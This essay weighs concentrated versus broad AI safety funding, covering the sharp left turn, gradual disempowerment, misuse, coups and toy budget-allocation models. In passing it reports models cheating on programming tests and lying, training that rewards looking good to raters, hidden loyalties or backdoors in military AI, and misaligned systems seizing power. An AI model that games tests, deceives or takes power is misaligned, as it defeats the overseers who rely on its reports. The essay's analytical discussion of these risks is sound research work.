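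Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can test the theory. Millions of people use AI systems in situations the systems' training never covered, and the systems rarely, if ever, plot to kill everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as weak evidence against the theory. Soares anticipated the complaint in 2022, predicting that AI systems would do better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn and that this would create a false sense of security. Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change this view, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without trouble, but couldn't say in advance which levels. Soares admitted that this was inconvenient, since sceptics might remain unconvinced until it was too late.

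The objection is partly right. Better behavior in current models would fit both Soares's theory and the theory that alignment is easy, so it wouldn't be evidence for one over the other. Soares could still be right, because a danger may exist only above some level of capability. But his confidence therefore depends heavily on the analogy with evolution and on general reasoning about intelligence, both of which other researchers dispute.

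### Do most research plans avoid the problem?

Soares judged other people's research by whether it would help a system keep its intended goals through the sharp left turn. One proposal was to make AI systems truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replied that researchers would first need a way to make truthfulness last. It should be easier to build an AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, because diamond has a simple physical definition. Soares thinks nobody knows how to do that either.

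Another proposal, eliciting latent knowledge, was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares expected the first system to develop concepts the second couldn't interpret, just when the first became dangerous. He was more encouraging about John Wentworth's research into whether very different minds form the same basic concepts. This research might help people identify an advanced AI's concepts and eventually direct its goals towards one of them.

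The essay presents these criticisms as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and Soares warned that it probably misrepresented some of their plans. Several researchers agreed that it had. Christiano, who worked on eliciting latent knowledge, said the project looked for concrete cases in which a proposed method would fail and then tried to fix them. He would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously as a central obstacle if those failures had kept leading back to it, but so far they hadn't. Another member of the project said it was meant to help people judge an AI's actions, not to solve the sharp left turn.

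A contributor to the truthfulness proposal likewise said it had never been a complete plan for alignment. Shah acknowledged favouring plans that mostly didn't address the sharp left turn, and said this was because such a turn seemed unlikely.

So Soares was largely right that these plans left the sharp left turn unsolved, but wrong about what some of them were for. Whether they should have addressed it depends on how likely such a turn is. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the essay, gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20%. At that probability, it would be reckless for the field to neglect the problem, but hard to justify putting almost everyone on it.

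### Where trial and error fails

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay by Wentworth, makes a case for concentration that doesn't depend on the sharp left turn. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argues that people will probably survive anyway if this process works for AI, and that if AI kills everyone, it will probably be because the process failed. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on situations in which trial and error doesn't work.

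Wentworth gives several reasons why it might fail:

- **People can hide problems while trying to remove them.** A software manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have just as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to the people rating it.
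- **People may not know what to ask.** An AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as requested. Nobody asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, so the AI doesn't mention it, and the design spreads around the world.
- **The harm may take decades to appear.** Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test wouldn't have revealed its effects on people's brains.
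- **The measure may differ from the aim.** A campaigner can use trial and error to find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Wentworth borrows this example from Christiano, who points out that the same method won't show whether Alice would help to create the kind of society Bob wants.

These examples support a focus on problems that are hard to notice, which isn't quite the same as a focus on misaligned goals. The AI that designs the generator does what its user asks, and leaded petrol has no goals. A funder convinced by Wentworth might pay for long-term studies of AI's effects, or for monitoring that makes hidden problems visible again.

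It's also risky to assume that people will fix every problem they can see. Shah says Google DeepMind can make only a few safety improvements to Gemini at a time, because a change to one part of the model can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away easily detectable problems, but admits that they could still fail, which would be particularly embarrassing.

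Wentworth's argument also shows where most of the danger is, but not where another research team would help most. Suppose there's a 70% chance that trial and error works for AI, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does and an 80% risk if it doesn't. Most of the danger is then in the case where trial and error fails, which contributes 24 percentage points to the overall risk, compared with 3.5 from the case where it works.

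Suppose a new team could reduce the risk in the easy case from 5% to 3%. That would lower the overall risk by 1.4 percentage points. Reducing the risk in the hard case from 80% to 79% would lower it by only 0.3 points. To do more good in the hard case, the team would need to reduce the risk there to below about 75%. That could be difficult, because research is often slower when nobody can tell whether an idea works.

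Researchers can sometimes turn a hard case into an easier one by producing the problem early, under safe conditions. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help, but only if they predict which problems will matter, reproduce all of them and find solutions that also work on the dangerous versions. Meeting all three conditions would be hard, but a team that reproduced just one important problem would give others something to test their ideas on.

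### How hard the problem looks now

By late 2025, some alignment researchers were quite positive about existing models. In an essay, Hubinger described most of them as "pretty well aligned" and thought it would be a fairly close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or those of a typical person. Hubinger still described alignment as "hard" and "unsolved" in the essay's title.

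Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and Leike wrote that it hadn't been obvious beforehand that models would stay aligned. Early on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, but Leike concluded that the problem increasingly looked solvable. This is modest evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, because more reinforcement learning was one of the changes researchers had expected to produce deceptive agents.

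*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to keep up with the growing stakes, even though more capable models were better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written specifications. A model that misbehaves half as often can still be more dangerous if people give it much more power.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. Greenblatt estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with significant investment in safety and the political will for countries to coordinate. This is a strong argument for doing more about misaligned goals, but part of the improvement would come from governments.

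Shah thinks governments may also need more help than alignment researchers do. If AI greatly speeds up work on making models more capable, Shah expects it to speed up alignment research by a similar amount, because the two require much the same skills. Governance requires different skills, and the people who do it may be less willing to rely on AI. Shah, who has worked on AI safety since 2017, named speeding up governance as one of the top two options for a career change.

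## Would well-aligned goals be enough to prevent catastrophe?

Even if researchers solved goal misalignment completely, so that every AI system did what its operators wanted, some operators might use AI to kill people or seize power. Others might hand over so much work to AI that most people lost their influence over society. Supporters of a broad portfolio see these dangers as reasons to work on other problems besides misaligned goals. Supporters of a concentrated focus often reply that aligned AI would help people deal with these dangers.

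### Harmful requests

An assistant that does whatever its user wants will help a doctor design a vaccine and a terrorist design a virus. Its developer can train it to refuse the terrorist, but the terrorist may disguise the request or steal the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the terrorist can also retrain it to stop refusing, and it will then have the goals its new operator intends.

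The danger from malicious users depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose 100 million people use a system and ten of them want to cause as many deaths as possible. They may achieve little if defenders can use the same AI to patch software before anyone breaks into it. But if one person can release a disease faster than everyone else can make and distribute a vaccine, it doesn't help much that nearly all users mean well. Making AI more obedient helps attackers as well as defenders, whereas cyberdefence and protection against disease help mainly defenders.

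### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to take it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

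| System | Why it has to serve people now | What could change if AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want | Money would no longer go mainly to workers |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems could keep harmful ideas going |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | Governments could raise money and suppress protests without them |

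When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, workers had received around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of it. People can usually buy coffee, for instance, because they can earn money by doing useful work. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose business to those that don't. As wages fall, companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

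In the milder version of this future, people live well on investments or government payments while AI systems make most of the important decisions. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

One remedy, taxing the businesses and sharing out the money, would make people depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Asking the government to protect human culture from AI would create a similar problem, because officials would gain more control over what citizens read and watch.

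Gradual loss of control does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. One system might raise a company's profits and another might cut a ministry's costs, each as instructed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. People already depend on electricity grids that few understand, but they can still vote for a government that will regulate the grid. To lose that option permanently, they would probably have to lose their importance as soldiers and officials as well as workers.

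*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while most police officers and civil servants were still human, citizens would keep much of their leverage. These scenarios therefore require AI that can replace people in nearly every important role, which is roughly what researchers worried about a sudden takeover also expect.

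### Power without followers

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to run their security forces. If AI systems did the surveillance, administration and fighting, a general or ruler would need far fewer followers. Better alignment could make this danger worse, because a system that reliably obeyed one person would carry out orders that human soldiers might reject.

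Developers could train military AI to follow the law instead of its commander. That would help only if nobody could secretly change the training, so someone would have to check the AI for hidden loyalties. Those checks are similar to searching for backdoors, which is part of monitoring.

A coup could also make misaligned goals more dangerous. A contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group might seize power, pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily have people supervise them. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have given them an excellent opportunity to take over. Preventing coups could therefore reduce the risk from misaligned AI too.

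### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, believes that interactions among many people, companies and AI systems are a separate source of existential risk. The main example in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is a "production web", in which companies adopt AI managers because competitors that do so make decisions faster. Automated mines, builders and manufacturers begin trading with one another and can eventually operate without people. They sell excellent products at low prices, so regulators struggle to show that they are doing harm. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

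Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in another they do the reverse. Banks may fail to keep up or may automate too. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production in every version. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than diverting one person. Similarly, reducing the competitive pressure on all companies might work better than aligning or switching off one company's AI.

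However, the production web isn't a clear case of aligned AI causing a disaster. The companies' real objectives come from training, are opaque, and turn out to be incompatible with human survival. Many people would call that goal misalignment. Critch agrees that giving the systems strong preferences against human extinction would be a natural remedy, and thinks both this and less competition are probably necessary.

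In another of Critch's examples, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each country threatens all-out retaliation if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. More reliable detectors or an agreement that reduced the threats would make this less likely, and neither remedy has much to do with an AI system's goals.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch puts the chance of extinction from losing control of an early AGI at about 35%, and the chance of extinction through the later automation of industry at another 50%. Critch clarifies that the two figures don't overlap. On these estimates, preventing every early loss of control would lower the total only from 85% to about 77%, if the later risk were just as high in the cases where early extinction was averted.

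Critch doesn't expect obedient AI to remove the later risk, because some of the people giving the orders would accept human extinction. They might care only about their own goals, or regard AI systems as humanity's rightful successors. Critch estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers would accept it, and perhaps as many as 10%. This estimate is informal, and it doesn't show that such people would prevail over everyone else. The 50% figure is therefore much more speculative than the claim that obedient AI can serve bad purposes.

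Critch responded by helping to found a healthcare company. Healthcare, farming and education serve people and not machines, so Critch hopes that profitable businesses in these industries will lobby for policies that keep people alive.

In 2022, Soares replied to an imaginary version of Critch who suggested persuading AI developers to stop racing one another. Soares said the chance to do this had passed by late 2015. He added that even if the developers agreed, they would still need a plan for what to do before someone outside the alliance built a dangerous system. He was also doubtful about governments because, in his view, officials can't tell real technical solutions from bad ones and building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. He suggested that anyone who disagreed should practise by getting the world to prepare for the next pandemic.

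This is a good reason to doubt that politics can replace technical research. An agreement between governments might give engineers more time to work out how to give an AI system the right goals, but it wouldn't solve that problem for them. But Critch mainly argues that technical research can't replace politics either, and Soares's reply doesn't refute that. Soares even says that sufficiently good global coordination would be enough to win, though he considers it far out of reach.

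### Should alignment come first?

The main reply in favor of a concentrated focus is that an aligned and very capable AI could help solve all the other problems. It could develop vaccines, find security flaws and advise governments on how to share wealth. A misaligned superintelligence could make all other safety work pointless. A commenter on Michael Dickens's *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) made this argument and concluded that alignment remained the most important problem. Even someone who thought misuse was just as dangerous could accept this argument as a reason to work on alignment first.

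Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on whom the AI is aligned to. The commenter had in mind an independent superintelligence with good values. Another participant in the same discussion replied that nearly all alignment researchers are instead working on an AI that does what people want. An obedient superintelligence would solve the problems its operators chose, and would help them dominate their neighbours if they wanted to.

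An AI that acted on its own good values might avoid this, but people would have to accept being overruled. Dickens mentions factory farming, which continues even though almost all moral philosophers agree that it's wrong. An AI that had worked out the right answer would have to do something many people didn't want. If researchers had made a mistake about its values, people might also be unable to correct it.

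Aligned superintelligence might also come too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that it could solve some of the challenges AI creates, but warns that other challenges will arrive first. For example, a terrorist could misuse a moderately capable model before superintelligence exists. Some solutions may also become harder to achieve later. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will build the most capable AI, but the country that builds it would then have less reason to agree.

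People would also have to use the help that aligned AI offered. A third commenter noted that several companies and about a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, but none had. AI would make such advice much cheaper without making leaders want it. Competition may also stop them from following it. A company's AI could correctly warn that replacing workers would weaken democracy, and the managers might replace them anyway because their rivals were about to.

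This last worry may exaggerate how much it costs to look after people. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, while a more humane group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the humane group's share of the economy will have fallen by about 31% by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, but its members will still be almost 7,000 times richer. This supports the alignment-first view, because aligned AI could manage their investments as well as anyone else's. But the calculation leaves out people with nothing to invest, and it assumes that a rival with an early lead won't take the group's property.

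So alignment is probably necessary for a good outcome, but that doesn't mean other work can wait. In another essay, Critch warns researchers against assuming that technical alignment work will benefit humanity no matter who applies it or how.

### Research, politics or delay

Dickens's own argument creates a problem for both sides. Dickens expects that if AI transforms the world within the next decade, ordinary research won't solve the problems that remain after alignment, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. Some are partly philosophical, and Dickens notes that philosophers have made little progress on comparable questions in 300 years. Getting even one of these problems wrong could be catastrophic, but most lines of research address only one.

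Dickens considers four alternatives:

- Study which kinds of work would help with all the problems at once.
- Pause the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to solve them.
- Build human-level AI and use it to work on them, then perhaps pause before superintelligence.
- Find ways to make a superintelligence more likely to solve them itself.

Dickens prefers a pause, despite doubts about whether it's achievable. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they mostly ignore the other problems, so there is less hope of solving those without a pause. But a pause would help only if people used the time well, and most people don't care much about the welfare of AI systems. Dickens is even less optimistic about relying on human-level AI to solve these problems. It will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, partly because nobody knows how to grade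 philosophy at the highest level, so it might start rapidly improving itself before it solves them.

A funder who agreed with Dickens might turn several of the ten research posts into jobs for political campaigners. That seems reasonable for problems such as a race between companies, which may fully understand the danger and still be unable to stop. Dickens's argument is less convincing as a general case against research. One commenter objected that only moral error and some questions about AI welfare are as intractable as Dickens suggests. Research can also reduce a risk without solving the whole problem, and campaigners need to know what to campaign for.

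Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they think research can begin now. Economists could measure how much of a country's output comes from AI and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Political scientists could track whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests. They are less hopeful about limits on the use of AI, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that accepted them might fall behind.

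Researchers have begun to study a smaller version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real-life chatbot use for signs that people are losing control of their own judgements. It doesn't treat all deference to a chatbot as harmful. Letting a chatbot correct a spreadsheet probably does no important harm, but someone who adopts its distorted account of a family quarrel, and acts on it, may have lost a good deal. Such studies can't establish that society as a whole is losing influence, a more permanent and structural change, but they can show developers which habits to discourage.

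*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* considers a future in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford to live. According to the paper, much of managing this risk depends on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Researchers can help design a welfare system, but governments have to pay for it, so much of the remedy may still be political.

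### Resilience without superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that alignment should take priority, for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that people and organisations will stay in control of AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of many jobs. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a median forecast, not a certainty.

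They recommend resilience, which broadly means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or a misaligned AI was responsible. This portfolio is broad, much of the work happens outside AI laboratories, and nobody has to predict which failure will come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic policies based on fear of superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that governments need an especially strong justification for restricting activities whose harms nobody has yet demonstrated. The case for a restriction is weaker if resilience could deal with the same risk. Dickens's pause would be hard to justify by this standard.

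*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first without staying that way. This is a serious gap in the argument that people will stay in control, because we can't infer much from slow adoption about what happens once much more capable systems are in use. But the paper grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because countries shouldn't slow their defences while their adversaries get better at attacking. A funder can therefore support resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology.

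Resilience is most useful against misuse and other disasters that leave institutions able to respond. It would do little against a superintelligence that could defeat any safeguard. It also works poorly against gradual disempowerment unless people act early, because the governments and courts they would rely on to recover might no longer need to listen to them.

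## When does splitting a limited budget reduce more risk?

A commenter on the third Pragmatic AI Safety essay called the programme's comparison between research funding and investment mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around their average, and will usually accept a slightly lower average return in exchange. People trying to prevent an existential catastrophe want to minimise a single probability, so the commenter argued that they probably have no reason to care about variance.

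Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 14%. One project would certainly lower it to 13%. Another has an even chance of lowering it to 11% and otherwise achieves nothing. Funding the second project leaves a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, the average of 11% and 14%. That's lower than 13%, so the second project is the better choice, even though a cautious investor offered a similar choice might take the certain gain.

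The commenter is right about variance, but that doesn't settle how to divide a budget. Investors dislike variance largely because a second million pounds does less for them than the first. Similarly, the second million spent on researching a problem may reduce the risk by less than the first. A good argument for spreading the money therefore has to start from how much each additional million reduces the risk, which the comparison with finance leaves out. The commenter still leaned towards a diverse portfolio because of what people would learn from it.

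### Dividing ten units

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the division can matter. Suppose there are two independent routes to catastrophe, with a 10% chance from misaligned goals and a 4% chance from everything else. A funder has ten units of effort, and each unit removes about 18% of the remaining risk on the route it goes to, so x units multiply that route's risk by exp(−0.2x). The total risk is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each route. With no effort on either route, this is 1 − (0.90 × 0.96), or 13.6%.

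The funder should spend each unit on whichever risk is larger at that point, because a unit removes 18% of the risk it is spent on. The first unit would lower the risk from misaligned goals from 10% to 8.2%, but would lower the other risk only from 4% to 3.3%. Misaligned goals remain the larger risk until that risk has also fallen to 4%. This happens when 10 × exp(−0.2x) = 4, where x is the number of units spent on misaligned goals, so x = ln(2.5) ÷ 0.2, or about 4.6 units. The two risks are then equal, so the funder divides the other 5.4 units equally. Misaligned goals end up with about 7.3 units and everything else with 2.7.

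| Units on misaligned goals | Units on everything else | Risk left from misaligned goals | Risk left from everything else | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

In this model, an equal split reduces risk slightly more than spending everything on misaligned goals, but an uneven split that favors misaligned goals does better than either. Two funders each had ten research posts to fill. The funder with a concentrated focus gave eight to alignment, which would leave a risk of 4.6%, while the funder with a broad portfolio gave it three, which would leave 6.4%. This result depends on the model's invented figures. If both routes had started at a 10% risk, an equal split would have been best.

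The best split also depends on the size of the budget. A funder with fewer than 4.6 units reduces risk most by spending all of them on misaligned goals, because that risk stays higher than the other even when it gets the whole budget. With a hundred units, the best split would be about 52 to 48.

### When half a solution is worth nothing

The model assumes diminishing returns, and the commenter doubted that alignment research had reached them. It's hard to make progress when almost nobody else is working on a problem, so the first few people in a field may each make the others more productive. Returns should diminish eventually, but the commenter didn't find it obvious when, because AI safety is so small compared with machine learning as a whole. Alignment work might also reduce existential risk only once it is fully mature.

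Suppose instead that alignment work achieves nothing until it receives eight units, and that the eighth unit cuts the risk posed by misaligned goals from 10% to 1%. Work on everything else has the same effect as before.

- Eight units on alignment and two elsewhere leave risks of 1% and 2.7%, or about 3.7% in total.
- An equal split leaves risks of 10% and 1.5%, or about 11.3% in total.

The equal split was slightly better than full concentration in the original model, but here it wastes half the budget. The best choice for a small budget also reverses. A funder with only seven units should now spend them all outside alignment, where they would lower the total risk from 13.6% to 10.9%, because they would achieve nothing in alignment. A funder with eight units should spend them all on alignment, which would lower the total risk to 5.0%.

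Real research rarely has such a sharp threshold. A half-finished method might make a moderately capable system safer, and a finished one might still fail. Concentration can still reduce more risk, provided that each extra researcher achieves more than the one before over some range of team sizes and the budget is large enough to get through that range.

### What other people are doing

A funder also has to consider what others are funding. In the model with diminishing returns, suppose others have already spent five units on misaligned goals. They have lowered that risk to 3.7%, which is less than 4%, so a new funder's first unit should go elsewhere.

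Now suppose alignment needs eight units before it works and other people have spent six. Their spending hasn't reduced the risk yet, but a funder who adds two more units would lower the total risk from 13.6% to 5.0%. Spending those two units elsewhere would lower it only to 12.4%. So although crowding is a reason to fund other areas when returns are diminishing, it can be a reason to join in when returns are increasing.

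Other funders' future spending also matters. If governments are certain to fund cyberdefence in five years, it may be a poor choice for a private funder today, unless the work can't wait.

These calculations treat all effort as interchangeable, but researchers are better at some kinds of work than others. The commenter was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. In the model with diminishing returns, before any effort has been spent, a specialist in cyberdefence should stay there only if they are at least 2.7 times as productive at it as they would be at alignment. Once the field has reached its best split, the next unit of effort is worth the same on either route, so even a small difference in skill should decide which one a researcher works on.

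Comparative advantage is what counts, and it depends on what a person would give up by switching areas. A team's best alignment researcher might do more good on security if the others are nearly as good at alignment but very bad at security.

Researchers can sometimes change fields fairly easily. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urges researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage, reports that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to important and neglected problems outside their usual work. The easier it is for researchers to move, the more a funder can divide the budget according to the risks rather than researchers' current fields.

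### Does uncertainty justify hedging?

Uncertainty about which failure will matter most is a common argument for a broad portfolio, but it doesn't justify one by itself. Suppose a funder thinks there's a 60% chance that misaligned goals are the main danger and a 40% chance that something else is, and that each grant reduces the danger it addresses by the same small amount. Moving a grant away from misaligned goals gives up a 60% chance of being useful for a 40% chance. The funder should therefore give everything to misaligned goals, and the same would be true at 51% and 49%.

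The funder might split the money anyway, to avoid the regret of having backed only the wrong side. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with a senior researcher at Oxford University, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a planning mistake.

Fear of regret can also deter people from worthwhile work that will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will arrive soon. Preparing for that could be well worthwhile, but in 99 cases out of 100 it will look like a waste afterwards, so it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on it.

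Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty justifies some hedging, because it produces diminishing returns. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000 years of one researcher's work. After the first 10 years of work, another 90 give a one-in-three chance of solving it. The next one-in-three chance takes 900 more years, and the last takes 9,000 more.

Cotton-Barratt concludes that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. The value of one more unit is then proportional to p/x, where p is the probability that people will face the problem and x is all the work that anyone will do on it before they need the answer. For the two routes in the example, the best division is the one that makes these values equal:

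10 ÷ x = 4 ÷ (10 − x)

This gives about 7.1 units to misaligned goals and 2.9 to everything else, close to the best split in the model with diminishing returns.

So a funder who knew that alignment would take eight units should concentrate the money, while one who had no idea whether it would take one unit or a thousand should usually spread it. Supporters of a concentrated focus who rely on a threshold have to know both that a small effort would be useless and that a large one would be enough, and it's hard to be confident of both when nobody has solved the problem.

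### Paying to find out

Hedging also makes sense if early results will show where the rest of the money should go. Suppose there's an even chance that eight units of alignment work will cut the risk from misaligned goals to 1%, and an even chance that no amount will reduce it. A funder with ten units who has to choose immediately should still put eight into alignment and two elsewhere. The total risk will be 3.7% if the alignment work succeeds and 12.4% if it doesn't, an average of 8.0%.

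Suppose the funder can spend one unit on a pilot study that reveals whether alignment works. If it does, the funder puts eight of the remaining nine units into alignment. If it doesn't, the funder spends all nine elsewhere. The average risk falls to 7.4%, even though the pilot doesn't reduce risk directly.

The gain comes entirely from being able to change the allocation after seeing the pilot's results. If the results arrived after the funder had to commit the other nine units, the best choice would be to spend eight on alignment and one elsewhere, and the average risk would be 8.6%, which is higher than with no pilot.

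This is probably the best argument for funding many areas at an early stage, and it fits the commenter's reason for favouring diversity. It supports small grants with clear tests, followed by larger grants to whatever worked, rather than equal funding for ten teams over ten years regardless of their results.

People also learn more quickly from some research projects than from others. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress with experiments on proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal that researchers can't yet test directly. A theoretical project may have no such test, so a funder could pay for years of it and still not know whether to continue. That makes the project less valuable as a pilot, though it doesn't make the theory less likely to be true or useful.

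### How much time is left

A pilot is only useful if people have time to act on its results, and by late 2026 there were signs that they might not have long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times during an 18-month experiment, and models could do tasks 32 times as long at the end as at the start.

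*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. The trend also seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

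However, everyday research is messier than a benchmark, and a funder who read a deadline for dangerous AI directly off METR's time-horizon chart would probably set it too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

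METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the assessment as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards, since a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

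#### Slow projects

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave an early account of how the value of different work depends on when it is done. Experts surveyed around that time gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040. People are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so research done decades early may address the wrong problem or produce a solution that better tools would make obsolete. Ord thought that specific research done that early might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Recruiting people could be worth ten times as much as work that did nothing to help the field grow, because recruits could find further recruits.

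Both points are weaker when little time remains. The danger is easier to see by then, so researchers are less likely to prepare for the wrong one. Growth also has less time to compound. A field that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large after twenty years, but only 1.7 times as large after three. Ord also mentioned research that has to happen in stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra money can't speed this up much, so it may only be worth doing if it starts early.

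Twelve years later, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argued that many people had become too quick to dismiss slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would have with unlimited time. By "transformative" he meant AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and fast enough at research to double the rate of scientific progress.

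That figure depends heavily on the forecast. Ord's median date was 2038. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast, the same book would lose slightly more than half its value, so it would have to be at least twice as good as a quick project to be worth choosing. Ord's essay appeared months before METR's findings at Anthropic, and anyone who agrees with Davidson about those findings should probably use a higher number than one in five.

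Even so, a funder shouldn't plan for a single date. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that such AI would arrive after 2050. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He said governments and universities should prepare more for an early arrival, but suspected that people already working on AI risk were relying too heavily on one.

#### Preparing for an early arrival

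Cotton-Barratt tried to calculate how much weight an early arrival deserves. In 2015 he compared work that would help if human-level AI came within twenty years with work that would help if it came in the following fifty. He collected a few estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the median of each:

- An early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one.
- Work on it was 1.5 times as well targeted, because people could see the problem more clearly.
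- The late problem would receive ten times as much work in total, so each unit spent on the early problem would count for ten times as much.

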